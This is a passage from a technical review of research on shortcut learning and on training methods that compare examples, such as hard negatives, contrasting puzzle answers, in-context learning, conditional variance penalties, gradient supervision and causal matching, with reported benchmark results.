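NegCLIP gained about 11 points on SugarCrepe, compared with 40 on ARO's word-order test for COCO. Even the 11-point gain may overstate its improvement, because SugarCrepe uses images and captions from COCO, the dataset NegCLIP trained on. NegCLIP gained almost nothing on BISCOR-CTRL.

The last two models in the table leave CLIP's representations unchanged and learn to match details of the image with details of the text. This worked much better on BISCOR-CTRL, so CLIP's representations must already have contained useful information that its usual comparison of images and captions missed. The title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes a similar problem. Training the added part on generated hard negatives raised its scores on SugarCrepe and BiVLC but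 lowered its score on BISCOR-CTRL. With a different base model, the BISCOR-CTRL score fell from 30.0 to 24.0. The paper suggests that generated negatives may encourage shortcuts.

*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes TripletCLIP, which uses a language model to write false captions and an image generator to make an image for each one. Every caption is then right for one image and wrong for another, so odd wording alone no longer shows that a caption is false. But if the generated images look artificial, a network may learn to match artificial images with machine-written captions. TripletCLIP did no better than NegCLIP on any of the three benchmarks, but it also trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the generated images.

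Hard negatives can also do harm if they are the only edited captions in training. The network may learn that any edit makes a caption wrong, and reject "the grass is being eaten by the horse" even though it is true. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) examines such correct rewordings, called hard positives. If training included them as positives, the network could no longer tell that a caption is wrong just because it was edited.

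Training with hard negatives may also make a model worse at other tasks. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no substantial drop in performance on five standard tasks, but *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding* (2025) says that hard-negative methods frequently weaken CLIP's general abilities.

*Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) describes SCRAMBLe, a 2025 method that refines the negatives by filtering generated captions to make them harder, and trains a model to prefer the true ones. SCRAMBLe scored 54.8% on Winoground, a small, hand-made test of whether models can match images with captions. The 2026 paper reports 66.0% without retraining, by giving a model more structured information when it answers. The two results come from different base models, so they do not show that training on hard negatives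 is the weaker method.

### Which pairs help

The duck example shows how much depends on the pairs. The anchor is still the duck on the lake, and each row below the first changes one image:

| Positive | Negatives | Loss if the encoder records only the background | Loss if it records only the kind of bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another crop of the anchor | Sparrow on a lawn, owl in a tree | 0.24 | 0.24 |
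| Another crop of the anchor | Sparrow on the lake, owl in a tree | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Another crop of the anchor | Another duck on a lawn, owl in a tree | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| The same duck on a lawn | Sparrow on a lawn, owl in a tree | 1.10 | 0.24 |

A negative helps when it shares the shortcut feature with the anchor but differs in the core feature, like the sparrow on the lake. A positive helps when it shares the core feature but not the shortcut, like the duck on the lawn. If that duck were used as a negative, it would also be hard for an encoder that recognises birds, but pushing it away would make the background more useful. Choosing negatives by similarity alone therefore does not guarantee an improvement. Supervised contrastive methods use labels to avoid treating two ducks as a negative pair, but two ducks on lakes would still share the shortcut. The pairs must also not introduce new cues,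 as the swapped captions did.

Variety in the data affects how much comparing pairs of images can help. In the bachelor's thesis *Impact of Dissimilarity Loss on Out of Distribution Generalization*, Cazacu (2026) placed handwritten digits on photographs and gave each digit its own set of backgrounds. An additional loss pushed apart the representations of images with the same digit and the same background, which was meant to stop a small network from representing all images with the same background in nearly the same way.

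With one background per digit, accuracy on new backgrounds was close to chance, and the additional loss helped little. It helped substantially with a moderate number of backgrounds. With more than 32 per digit, the network learned the digits without the additional loss, and adding it slightly reduced accuracy. The backgrounds still identified the digit perfectly in training, but there were probably too many for such a small network to memorise easily.

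## Does showing several examples in one input force a network to compare them?

Putting several examples in one input lets a network relate them directly, much as the managers in the negotiation experiments read two cases together. But if part of the input is enough to predict the answer, the network can learn to ignore the rest.

### Analogies between shapes and lines

Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*, trained networks on visual puzzles. Each puzzle has three source panels that follow some relation, two target panels and four possible answers. The network must pick the answer that makes the target panels follow the same relation. For example, if the number of shapes rises steadily across the source panels and the lines in the target panels get darker, the right answer has even darker lines.

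The four relations are steady progression and the logical relations AND, OR and XOR. Each can apply to any of seven domains, which are the type and colour of the lines and the type, colour, size, number and position of the shapes. With ten possible values in each domain, there are about ten million different puzzles. The researchers generated 600,000 for training.

A small convolutional network turned each panel into a list of numbers. A recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time, then took in the source panels, the target panels and one of the answers, and scored that answer. The highest-scoring answer was the network's choice.

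Hill's group trained this network in two ways that differed only in the wrong answers. In ordinary training, the wrong answers showed random values from the target domain, such as lines of some other shade. In contrasting training, each wrong answer completed the target panels with a relation other than the one in the source. The researchers took this idea from structure-mapping theory and wanted the network to compare relations instead of appearances.

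One test used new pairings of domains. The researchers withheld seven of the 49 combinations of source and target domain. A network might then have trained on the number of shapes and on the colour of lines, but never have had to carry a relation from one to the other. On test puzzles with contrasting wrong answers, it scored 83% after contrasting training and 58% after ordinary training. The article's appendix gives a wider gap for the same test, 87% against 48%, without explaining the difference. It also reports these results:

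| Test puzzles | Wrong answers in the test | Ordinary training | Contrasting training | Both kinds mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairings of domains | Contrasting | 48% | 87% | 88% |
| New pairings of domains | Ordinary | 82% | 70% | 79% |
| Interpolation | Contrasting | 45% | 93% | 89% |
| Interpolation | Ordinary | 89% | 65% | 87% |
| Extrapolation | Contrasting | 43% | 62% | 56% |
| Extrapolation | Ordinary | 44% | 45% | 39% |

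For interpolation, the training puzzles left out every other value in each domain. For extrapolation, they left out the upper half of the range, so the test shapes could be larger or darker than any in training. Contrasting training helped much less with extrapolation.

Training with only plausible wrong answers also lowered accuracy on most puzzles with ordinary wrong answers, for instance from 89% to 65% on interpolation. A network trained this way gets no practice rejecting panels that fit no relation. Mixing the two kinds of wrong answer restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, but did not help with extrapolation.

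### Solving the puzzle without the source

The researchers then trained a network without the source panels, which are the only way to know which relation the answer should follow. With ordinary training, this network still scored 97%, as high as the full network's score on its own training puzzles in the interpolation experiment. With contrasting training, it scored 32%, compared with 25% for chance.

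A version of the task with numbers makes the shortcut easier to see. Here the relations were functions such as the minimum, maximum, sum and range of a set. In this invented example, the source numbers are 3, 4 and 8, with the answer 8, and the target numbers are 2, 5 and 9:

| Wrong answers | Choices | What the target numbers alone reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9, 12, 31, 50 | Only 9 is the minimum, maximum, sum or range |
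| Contrasting | 9, 2, 16, 7 | Every choice is one of these |

When the wrong answers are random, a network can learn the possible relations and pick the only choice that fits any of them. When the wrong answers are contrasting, it has to use the source, where the answer was the maximum. On new pairings in this version, networks trained with contrasting wrong answers scored 89%, while those trained with random ones scored 25%, which is chance.

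Hill and colleagues also tried to produce useful wrong answers without designing them by hand. They generated many at random and trained only on those that the network scored highest, which raised accuracy to 77%. When they removed candidates that satisfied one of the relations, accuracy fell to 43%. Most of the benefit therefore came from wrong answers that fitted another relation, though other confusing answers helped too. A second network that learned to generate confusing answers brought accuracy to 62%.

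Both kinds of training put the source and target panels in the same input, so showing them together was not enough to force the network to compare them. The ordinary network may have made some use of the source, since it scored 45% on the contrasting interpolation puzzles, more than a network without the source scored even after contrasting training. But ordinary training did little to encourage more use of the source, because the shortcut already solved nearly all the training puzzles.

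The remedy was also a change to the data. Contrasting training made all four answers complete some relation, so the network could no longer use that feature as a shortcut to the right one. The number of puzzles, the network and the loss stayed the same. Supporters of varied data can fairly claim this result, but supporters of comparison can reply that the network learned to compare once the shortcut was useless, and could then compare domains it had never seen paired. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct, because the right answer depends on the source by design and no pooled version of the task exists.

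Four architectures all did better after contrasting training than after ordinary training when tested on new pairings, with an equal mix of both kinds of test puzzle. The gain ranged from 5 points for a ResNet-50 to 23 for a network designed to relate panels to one another. Results after ordinary training varied widely between random starts, so the smallest gain is uncertain.

### Same or different

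Deciding whether two shapes in an image are the same also requires a comparison, and again the input contains both shapes. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) trained networks on ten versions of this task, each with its own kind of shape, such as arrows or irregular polygons. After ordinary training, networks with two, four or six convolutional layers averaged about 50% accuracy, which is chance, on new images with the same kinds of shape, although the two-layer network learned two of the versions.

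The researchers then used meta-learning, which trains a network to learn well from a few examples. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take 4 to 10 labelled images, the support set, and three more, the query set, all with the same kind of shape.
2. Adjust a copy of the network with a gradient step on the support set: θ′ = θ − α∇L_support(θ), where θ stands for the parameters and α for the size of the step.
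3. Compute the adjusted copy's loss on the query set, L_query(θ′).
4. Change the original parameters θ to lower that loss.

The loss therefore depends on how the examples are related, because what the network learns from the support set has to help it with the query set. Learning to recognize sameness always helps, but learning a detail of one polygon is unlikely to.

The six-layer network now scored almost 100% on the kinds of shape it had trained on. When the researchers left one kind out of training and tested on it, accuracy was about 95% for seven of the ten kinds and lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. The ordinary networks had trained on the same images, from both the support and query sets, as one flat list, so more varied data cannot explain the difference.

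The comparison was less equal in other ways. Only the meta-trained networks practised on a few labelled images with the new kind of shape before each test. The two methods used different learning rates, and meta-learning does extra computation for its practice steps. The ordinary networks' result is also suspiciously low. Earlier work had found that convolutional networks could learn this task for familiar kinds of shape and failed mainly on new ones. Here the ordinary networks mostly failed on the familiar kinds too, so they had hardly learned the task at all, rather than learning a shortcut that worked in training and failed later. Better settings might have helped them.

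### Examples in a prompt

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. The prompt contains several solved examples followed by a new case for the model to answer. Because the whole prompt is one input, the model can compare the new case with the solved ones, but it can also ignore them and rely on what it learned in training.

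Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found the second outcome on Waterbirds. They trained a transformer on two million sequences, each with up to 512 labelled images followed by one to classify. A pretrained network had already turned every image into a vector of 768 numbers. Worst-group accuracy was essentially the same with 512 examples as with two. Because the task was the same in every sequence, the network could store the difference between waterbirds and landbirds in its parameters and gained nothing from the examples. Like Hill's network without the source, it did the task without comparing anything.

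Two changes made the network use its examples. First, the researchers shuffled the 768 positions of the image vectors differently for each sequence. A position that indicated a waterbird in one sequence might indicate something else in the next, so the network had to work out the task from the examples. Second, they chose the images to classify so that the type of bird was independent of the background, while the examples kept their correlation. A rule that relied on the background would fit the examples but fail on the images to classify.

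On a version of Waterbirds with an artificially strong background signal, a network trained this way beat ordinary training and group DRO at every number of examples. Like group DRO, this method needed background labels during training.

However, the network had learned to ignore only one shortcut. When it was trained on the original Waterbirds and tested on the version with the stronger background signal, it classified every image correctly if the background matched the bird and misclassified all the others. When the task was to name the background instead of the bird, its worst-group accuracy was 9.3%.

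The researchers then trained the network on many tasks, using pairs drawn from 191 categories in iNaturalist. To create shortcuts, they replaced some features in a minority of each category's images with features from the other category, choosing different features each time. With this variety, the network made some use of the examples even without shuffling. With shuffling, it showed almost no reliance on the planted shortcuts, including in categories it had never seen. It also outperformed ordinary training and group DRO on Waterbirds without having trained on that dataset. It still failed completely when the background signal was strong. In intermediate versions, it continued to work until the added signal reached about 40% of the average length of an image vector.

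### How varied the tasks must be

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how much variety a transformer needs. Each of their tasks is a rule

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀,

with its own ten weights. The prompt gives examples of x and y, and the network has to predict y for a new x. Without noise, ten examples are normally enough to calculate the weights, and the same calculation works for every task.

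The weights form a vector of length 1, so each task is a point on a sphere. The researchers drew training tasks from a cap, the set of points within an angle φ of a fixed direction. When φ is 15°, all the tasks are similar, and a network can predict fairly well without learning much from the examples. When φ is 180°, the cap is the whole sphere.

Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap but worse on tasks outside it. Networks trained on larger caps had about equally low error everywhere on the sphere, even for tasks almost opposite the centre of the cap. The threshold was the same for networks with two, three and ten layers, but adding noise to y raised it to about 135°.

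Reaching the threshold requires training on most of the tasks. In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° contains about 94% of the sphere, so the network generalised to the 6% of tasks furthest from its training. In three dimensions, the same cap contains only 75%. Since the threshold was nearly the same in both cases, the angle seems to matter more than the share of tasks that training covers.

Variety in this sense is separate from the number of tasks, which the researchers varied from 4 to 2,048. When trained on few tasks, the network memorised them and failed on new ones, even inside the cap. When trained on many tasks from a narrow cap, it handled new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. It needed many tasks with a wide spread to work everywhere.

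Narrow training also had an advantage when the new task resembled the training tasks. If the prompt contained only a few examples, networks trained on small caps predicted better within their cap than least squares, the standard general method.

These tasks contain no planted shortcut and are much simpler than language, so the 120° figure does not apply to language models. Goddard and colleagues also cite studies in which transformers failed on other kinds of change, such as test tasks at right angles to all the training tasks.

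### Misleading cues in prompts

Examples in a prompt can introduce a shortcut. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested this on GPT-2 and OPT, two model families that are now old. They gave a model four film reviews labelled positive or negative, and added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the examples with one of the labels. When they added the same sentence to test reviews that should receive the other label, the accuracy of the largest model, OPT-13B, fell from 96% to 62%. Adding the sentence only to the prompt, or only to the test reviews, changed accuracy by a few points at most, so the model had connected the sentence with its label in the prompt and used that connection when classifying the test reviews.

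Marking one example out of eight lowered accuracy more than marking four did. Tang's group concluded that larger models are more vulnerable, but the results vary by dataset. From the smallest OPT model to the largest, the drop in accuracy grew from 22 to 34 points on these film reviews and shrank from 50 to 35 on product reviews.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tried to train this weakness out of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models from 2024. They paired each question with a copy that contained a hint, such as "I believe the answer is B", and trained the model to respond the same way to both. This is a form of exemplar comparison, similar to the penalty on pairs in the two-feature model. They tried four methods, which match the model's answers, its internal activations, its attention patterns or how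 often it gives the suggested answer between the two versions.

All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often, but they had a weaker effect on five other kinds of cue, including wrongly labelled examples in the prompt and irrelevant squares that marked some of the examples. On Llama, the method that matches answers barely changed how often the model followed these other cues.

Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The researchers point out that a model can minimise all of these losses by ignoring the hint. The training data also favoured ignoring hints, since 80% of the hints were wrong.

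Neither study tested a leading model from 2025 or 2026. GPT-5.1's poor results on images with false descriptions suggest that text in a prompt can still mislead newer models, but that test did not measure whether a model copies a cue from solved examples.

### Whether comparison depends on variety

In most of these experiments, networks learned to compare only after a change to the data had made the easier rules useless. Hill's group changed the wrong answer choices, Harutyunyan's group changed the task from one sequence to the next, and Goddard's group widened the range of tasks. These results suggest that networks learn to compare largely because the data is varied in the right way, so comparison is not really an alternative to varied data. The same-different experiment is a partial exception, because its ordinary networks did not benefit from the same variety. But it always used many kinds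 of shape, so it does not show whether meta-learning would work with only one or two.

Animals may face a similar limit. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) note that how well animals apply "same" and "different" to new objects depends critically on the diversity of the objects they trained on. For networks, they found that the way objects are represented also matters. If every object has its own input unit, the unit for a new object was never active in training, so the network has not learned how to use it, no matter how many other objects it trained on. When the researchers represented each object by a random pattern across shared units, networks learned a notion of equality that also worked for objects they had never encountered.

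Designers can also build the comparison in. Barak and Loewenstein (2024), in *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, gave networks with random parameters a sequence of five images in which one feature, such as the size of the shapes, increased steadily. The network had to choose the next image from four options. For each puzzle it started afresh and took ten training steps on the five images alone, with a loss that compared each image with the next:

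(Z(xᵢ) − Z(xᵢ₊₁) + θ)²

Here Z(x) is a single number the network computes from an image, and θ is the expected step in Z between neighbouring images in the sequence. The network then selected the option that best continued the sequence.

The network averaged 58%, where chance is 25%, without having trained on any other puzzle. Accuracy fell as more of the other features varied at random. The researchers had written into the loss that the network should compare neighbouring images and that the relevant feature would change by equal steps, so the network only had to find a feature that behaved this way.

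## With the same examples, does training on their relations add anything?

Putting several examples into one input changes the task, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of comparison. A loss that relates examples allows a more direct test, because two networks can train on the same labelled images while only one uses information about which images belong together.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, ran several such tests, most of them on celebrity photographs from CelebA. In one, a network had to decide whether a person was wearing glasses. The researchers compressed only the photographs of people wearing glasses, which lowered their quality in a way people can barely see. After pooled training on 20,000 photographs, a small convolutional network had an error rate of 2% on new photographs prepared in the same way. When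 the researchers instead compressed the new photographs of people without glasses, the error rate was 65%.

### Grouping photographs of the same person

CelebA often contains several photographs of the same person. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen put photographs in one group if they showed the same person and had the same label. They then trained a second network with a penalty on differences within each group:

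C = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/|Sⱼ|) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μⱼ)²

Here m is the number of groups, Sⱼ is the set of images in group j, f(xᵢ) is the network's score for image i, and μⱼ is the average score in group j. A photograph without a partner forms a group of one and adds nothing to C. Training minimises the pooled loss plus λC. This method, conditional variance regularisation, extends the pair penalty from the two-feature example to larger groups and full networks.

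Both networks had the same architecture, images and training procedure. The penalty reduced the error rate on the reversed photographs from 65% to 28%, but raised the i.i.d. error rate from 2% to 13%.

Counterexamples cannot explain the improvement here, as they could in the two-feature example, where every pair contained one. The researchers grouped only photographs with glasses, all of which had reduced quality, so pooling them could only reinforce the link between poor quality and glasses. The useful information was in the small differences in quality between photographs of the same person, which pooled training does not use.

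Photographs of the same person also differ in pose, lighting and much else. To vary only quality, the researchers paired 5,000 photographs with copies at a different reduced quality. Pooled training on the enlarged set did about as badly as before, while the penalty cut the error rate on reversed photographs to 13%. However, anyone who knows that quality is the problem can also compress the photographs of people without glasses, which removes the correlation and may make the pairs unnecessary. The 28% figure is therefore more relevant to a shortcut that nobody has identified.

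### Fifty pairs of stick figures

The researchers repeated the comparison with other shortcuts. In each row below, both networks trained on the same images:

| Task | Shortcut feature | Grouped images | Error with pooled training, i.i.d. / changed test | Error with the penalty, i.i.d. / changed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses or none | Image quality | 5,000 | 2% / 65% | 13% / 28% |
| Man or woman | Glasses | 500 | 2% / 39% | 6% / 24% |
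| Adult or child (stick figures) | Movement | 50 | 3% / 41% | 4% / 9% |
| Horse or elephant | Colour | 250 | 24% / 52% | 30% / 30% |

The stick figures gave the clearest result. Height separated adults from children, but the children in the training images also moved more. In a training set of 20,000 images, 50 pairs showing the same figure in slightly different poses removed most of the extra error. With 20 pairs, the results varied widely between runs, and with 500 or 2,000 they were similar to those with 50. More pairs did not help pooled training, because the added children also moved a lot and the added adults stood still. However, these images are very simple, and little besides the pose changed within a pair.

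The researchers added grey copies of 250 elephant photographs. Elephants are nearly grey already, so in pooled training the copies are further evidence that grey animals are elephants. With the penalty, the same copies discourage the shortcut, because each copy differs from its original only in colour.

In the task with men and women, the choice of grouped images also affected pooled training. When all the grouped photographs showed men, the error rate on the changed test was 49.4% with pooled training and 35.7% with the penalty. When half of them showed women, the rates were 38.5% and 24.1%. The training set was the same size in both cases, so a better balance of images lowered the error of pooled training by about 11 points, and comparing the images through the penalty lowered it by another 14.

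Another experiment on this task is relevant to the view that networks already have the right features. The researchers kept the features of an ImageNet-pretrained network fixed and trained only a last layer. Adding the penalty lowered the error rate on the changed test from 30.3% to 21.7%, while the i.i.d. error rate rose only from 5.5% to 5.9%. The penalty could change only the weights of existing features, so comparison can work by reweighting them. Deep feature reweighting needs a set of images with group labels, whereas this method used photographs of the same people.

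### Whether it matters who is in the photograph

A penalty might help simply by restraining the network, regardless of which images are compared. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested this by penalising differences in score between all images with the same label and, separately, the variance of all scores. Neither penalty did better than pooled training in the changed test with men and women.

They also tried pairing photographs that had the same label but showed different people. In a version of the glasses task where photographs with glasses were brighter, the penalised network then performed much more like the pooled one than it did when each pair showed the same person. The benefit therefore came mainly from knowing which photographs showed the same person.

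The penalty also helped without a planted shortcut. The researchers drew five training sets of about 290 photographs, each showing only ten people, and tested the networks on photographs of other people. With so few people, background or lighting can be correlated with glasses by chance. The penalty lowered the error rate for all five training sets, by 2.2 to 6.8 percentage points. The researchers chose the settings for both methods using a validation set of 2,766 photographs, more than nine times the size of each training set. Someone with so little training data would rarely have that many labelled photographs to set aside for validation.

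Another test added rotated copies of handwritten digits to the training data. For every number of copies tried, from 100 to 5,000, the penalty gave a lower error rate on rotated digits than pooling the same copies. The penalty can therefore reduce the number of augmented images needed, even where augmentation alone would work with enough images.

### How many pairs a linear model needs

The researchers' theory explains why so few pairs can be enough. Suppose that an image x is the sum of a part that depends on the core features and a part Ws, where s lists the q shortcut features and W is a fixed matrix. A linear model scores the image by θ·x. If two images have the same core features and the penalty is infinitely strong, they must get the same score:

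θ·(x − x′) = θ·W(s − s′) = 0.

Each pair rules out one direction in which the score could depend on the shortcut features. If there are q shortcut features, q pairs that differ in independent directions rule out all dependence on them. The two-feature example has a single shortcut feature, so one pair is enough. A neural network does not respond to shortcut features linearly, so the theorem does not give the number of pairs needed in the experiments above.

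Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also prove that pooled training almost surely leaves some weight on the shortcut features, which makes its loss infinite if those features can shift without limit. This result overstates the practical problem, because any nonzero weight, however small, makes the loss infinite, and real shifts have limits.

For small shifts, a second theorem gives the right strength for the penalty. It uses a version of the penalty based on the standard deviation of the loss within each group. If ξ measures how far the shortcut features can shift relative to their usual variation within a group, the worst loss is approximately

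ordinary loss + √ξ × average standard deviation of the loss within groups.

So λ should be √ξ, which depends on how large a shift one expects. An i.i.d. validation set contains no information about the size of that shift. The researchers suggest using the largest λ that does not raise the validation loss much. In the first glasses task, where the i.i.d. error rate rose from 2% to 13%, this rule might have led to a weaker penalty and a smaller gain.

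### Supervising the gradient

Unlike photographs of the same person, which share a label and differ in other ways, the two examples in a counterfactual pair have different labels but are otherwise similar. In *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020) used such pairs to teach a network which changes to the input should affect its answer.

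The gradient of a network's score with respect to its input, g, is the direction of change in the input that raises the score fastest. If x₂ belongs to the class in question and x₁ is its counterpart outside the class, moving from x₁ to x₂ should raise the score for that class. The method, called gradient supervision, therefore adds a loss that is smallest when g points in the direction d = x₂ − x₁:

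1 − (g·d) / (‖g‖ ‖d‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the noisy two-feature example, pooled training gave the core feature a weight of 1.39 and the shortcut feature a weight of 0.98. The gradient of a linear score is just its weights, so g = (1.39, 0.98). A pair that changes only the core feature, from (−1, 3) to (1, 3), gives d = (2, 0). The added loss is

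1 − 1.39 / √(1.39² + 0.98²) = 0.18,

and it reaches zero only when the shortcut weight does. Shrinking both weights together leaves it unchanged, because the cosine ignores length.

Teney and colleagues compared three ways of training the same model: on the original data, on the original and edited data pooled, and on both with the gradient loss added. As a control, they also applied the gradient loss to random pairs. The text tasks were judging whether a review is positive and natural language inference, and the image task was naming all the objects in a photograph. People had edited the texts to change their labels, and a program had removed objects from the photographs. The scores are accuracy for text and mean average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, for photographs:

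| Task and test data | Original data | Edited data added | Gradient loss added | Gradient loss with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, original | 82.6 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 49.2 |
| Film reviews, edited | 55.3 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 52.0 |
| Tweets | 61.0 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| Inference, original | 42.0 | 39.1 | 44.4 | 40.4 |
| Inference, edited | 59.0 | 57.8 | 61.2 | 58.6 |
| Inference, MultiNLI | 46.0 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 45.7 |
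| Objects, original photographs | 71.8 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 71.8 |
| Objects, edited photographs | 58.1 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 63.9 |
| Objects, unseen combinations | 54.8 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 56.1 |

Training with the gradient loss did better than pooling the same data in every row, by 0.8 to 5.3 points. On the edited reviews, most of the gain came from the edited data, which raised accuracy by 33.4 points, while the loss added another 2.5. On photographs with combinations of objects that never occurred in training, the loss added 1.7 points, slightly more than the 1.2 from the new data.

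On the photographs, random pairs made almost no difference, so the gain depended on having the right pairs. Random pairs are a weaker control on the reviews, where they reduced accuracy to about chance. This shows that strongly enforcing the wrong relations does harm, but a milder restraint on the gradient might still have helped as much as the right pairs. On MultiNLI, random pairs recovered 3.3 of the 4.4 points that the loss gained over pooled training, so the choice of pairs accounts for only about one point.

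The text models were also very simple. They averaged the vectors of the words in a sentence, which discards word order, so they could not distinguish "the judge paid the actor" from "the actor paid the judge". Calculating the gradient loss takes two extra backward passes at each step, and the researchers did not report training the pooled models for longer to compensate.

### A gain that came from yes-or-no questions

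Teney's group also tested visual question answering on VQA-CP, a dataset in which the usual answer to each kind of question differs between training and test, so a model that has learned to answer from the first few words of the question does badly on the test. The researchers made counterfactual examples by hiding the parts of an image that people had looked at to answer the question and marking every answer as wrong. About 7% of the training examples had a counterfactual.

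With a strong base model, adding the gradient loss raised accuracy from 46.0% to 46.8%. On a second test, which kept only the parts of the image that people had looked at, it rose from 44.2% to 46.2%. The paper presents this as a gain from comparison, but the results by type of question make it doubtful:

| Type of question | Full test, edited data pooled | Full test, with the loss | Focused test, edited data pooled | Focused test, with the loss |
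|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 61.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% | 63.5% |
| Number | 15.6% | 15.3% | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| Other | 46.0% | 45.9% | 42.2% | 41.4% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from yes-or-no questions. Teney and colleagues warn that scores on these vary greatly and that a model answering at random can reach 62%, so they trained a weaker base model on the "other" questions alone. When they added the loss, this model's accuracy fell from 45.0% to 44.7% on the full test and from 40.6% to 38.3% on the focused test, although they claim in the text that the loss improved both base models.

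### Pairing by class is not enough

Most datasets don't record who is in a photograph or which example someone edited to make another. One could still use their labels to pair examples of the same class from different environments, but *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) shows with a small example why this can fail.

A core feature c determines the label, which is positive when c is at least zero. The network cannot observe c directly. It receives two measurements, x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a, where a is 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 0 in the test environment. The environments also contain different examples:

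| Environment | a | c for negative examples | c for positive examples | x₁ for negative examples | x₁ for positive examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | −2 to 0 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Training 2 | 2 | −3 to −1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Test | 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |

The rule "positive if x₁ is at least 1.5" classifies all the training examples correctly and is the maximum-margin rule, which gradient descent approaches. Matching the two environments class by class does not rule it out, because within each class x₁ has the same distribution in both environments. In the test environment, the rule misses three quarters of the positive examples and classifies 62.5% of all examples correctly.

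Now suppose someone knows that two examples, one from each training environment, show the same object, with c = 1.5. Their measurements are (2.5, 1) and (3.5, 2). A linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is the same for both only if

2.5w₁ + w₂ = 3.5w₁ + 2w₂, so w₂ = −w₁.

The score then depends only on x₁ − x₂, which is c. One pair is enough to force the network to use the core feature, and the labels set the threshold.

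Mahajan and colleagues propose a method called MatchDG for finding such pairs when nobody has recorded them:

1. Pair each example with a random example of the same class from another environment.
2. Train a network with a contrastive loss that pulls the pairs together and pushes examples of different classes apart.
3. Every few passes through the data, pair each example again, now with the nearest example of its class in the other environment, according to the network's representations.
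4. Train a new network to classify the examples, with a penalty on the distance between the representations of the final pairs.

The method relies on examples of the same class having more similar core features than examples of different classes. It can fail if the network in step 2 measures similarity by a shortcut feature.

### Random, learned and true pairs

To measure how much the choice of pairs matters, Mahajan's group used images of handwritten digits and of clothing, each rotated to several angles. Each angle was one environment, and a true pair showed the same original image at two angles. The networks trained on two, three or five angles between 15° and 75°, and the test used 0° and 90°:

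| Images | Training angles | Pooled training | Random pairs of the same class | Learned pairs | True pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 | 93.0% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| Digits | 3 | 76.2% | 78.3% | 83.6% | 89.7% |
| Digits | 2 | 59.7% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| Clothing | 5 | 77.9% | 77.0% | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Clothing | 3 | 36.1% | 38.4% | 43.8% | 54.0% |
| Clothing | 2 | 26.1% | 26.9% | 33.0% | 41.8% |

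With the same images, training on true pairs beat pooled training in every row. On digits, the gain was 3 points with five angles and almost 21 with two, so comparison helped most when the data were least varied. But pooled training on five angles did better than true pairs on two or three. The extra angles also added more images and were closer to the test angles, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

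Every kind of digit appears at every angle in these data, so rotation is not a shortcut. The experiment tests whether a network can handle new values of a feature that is independent of the label. Comparison still helped, because the pairs also contained information about how an image changes when it rotates.

The researchers then mixed true and random pairs in fixed proportions, with five training angles. This changes only the quality of the pairs, not the images, the penalty or the balance of the data. With 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% true pairs, accuracy on digits was 93.4%, 93.8%, 94.0%, 94.7% and 96.0%. Accuracy on clothing rose from 77.0% with no true pairs to 81.6% with all true pairs, and more than half of that gain came between 75% and 100%. A minority of wrong pairs can therefore remove much of the benefit. Training on the learned pairs gave accuracy between that of random and true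 pairs, although MatchDG's first network identified the true partner in only 28.9% of cases for digits and 17.9% for clothing. A wrong partner may still be useful if the two images have similar shapes.

Pair choice mattered less in another version of the digits test, with 1,000 images per angle and a smaller network. Pooled training averaged 94.1%, random pairs of the same class 97.1% and true pairs 97.8%. Most of the gain required only the class labels and angles, which shows why a random-pair control is necessary.

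A separate experiment did involve a shortcut. Its data, similar to those of Shah and colleagues, had a simple feature whose link to the label changed between environments and a more complex feature whose link stayed the same. On test data where the simple feature was always noisy, pooled training scored 57.6%, training with random same-class pairs scored 59.5%, and training with pairs that had the same value of the complex feature scored 77.8%. But making those last pairs required knowing the complex feature's value, which people normally wouldn't know for real images.

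### Well-tuned pooled training

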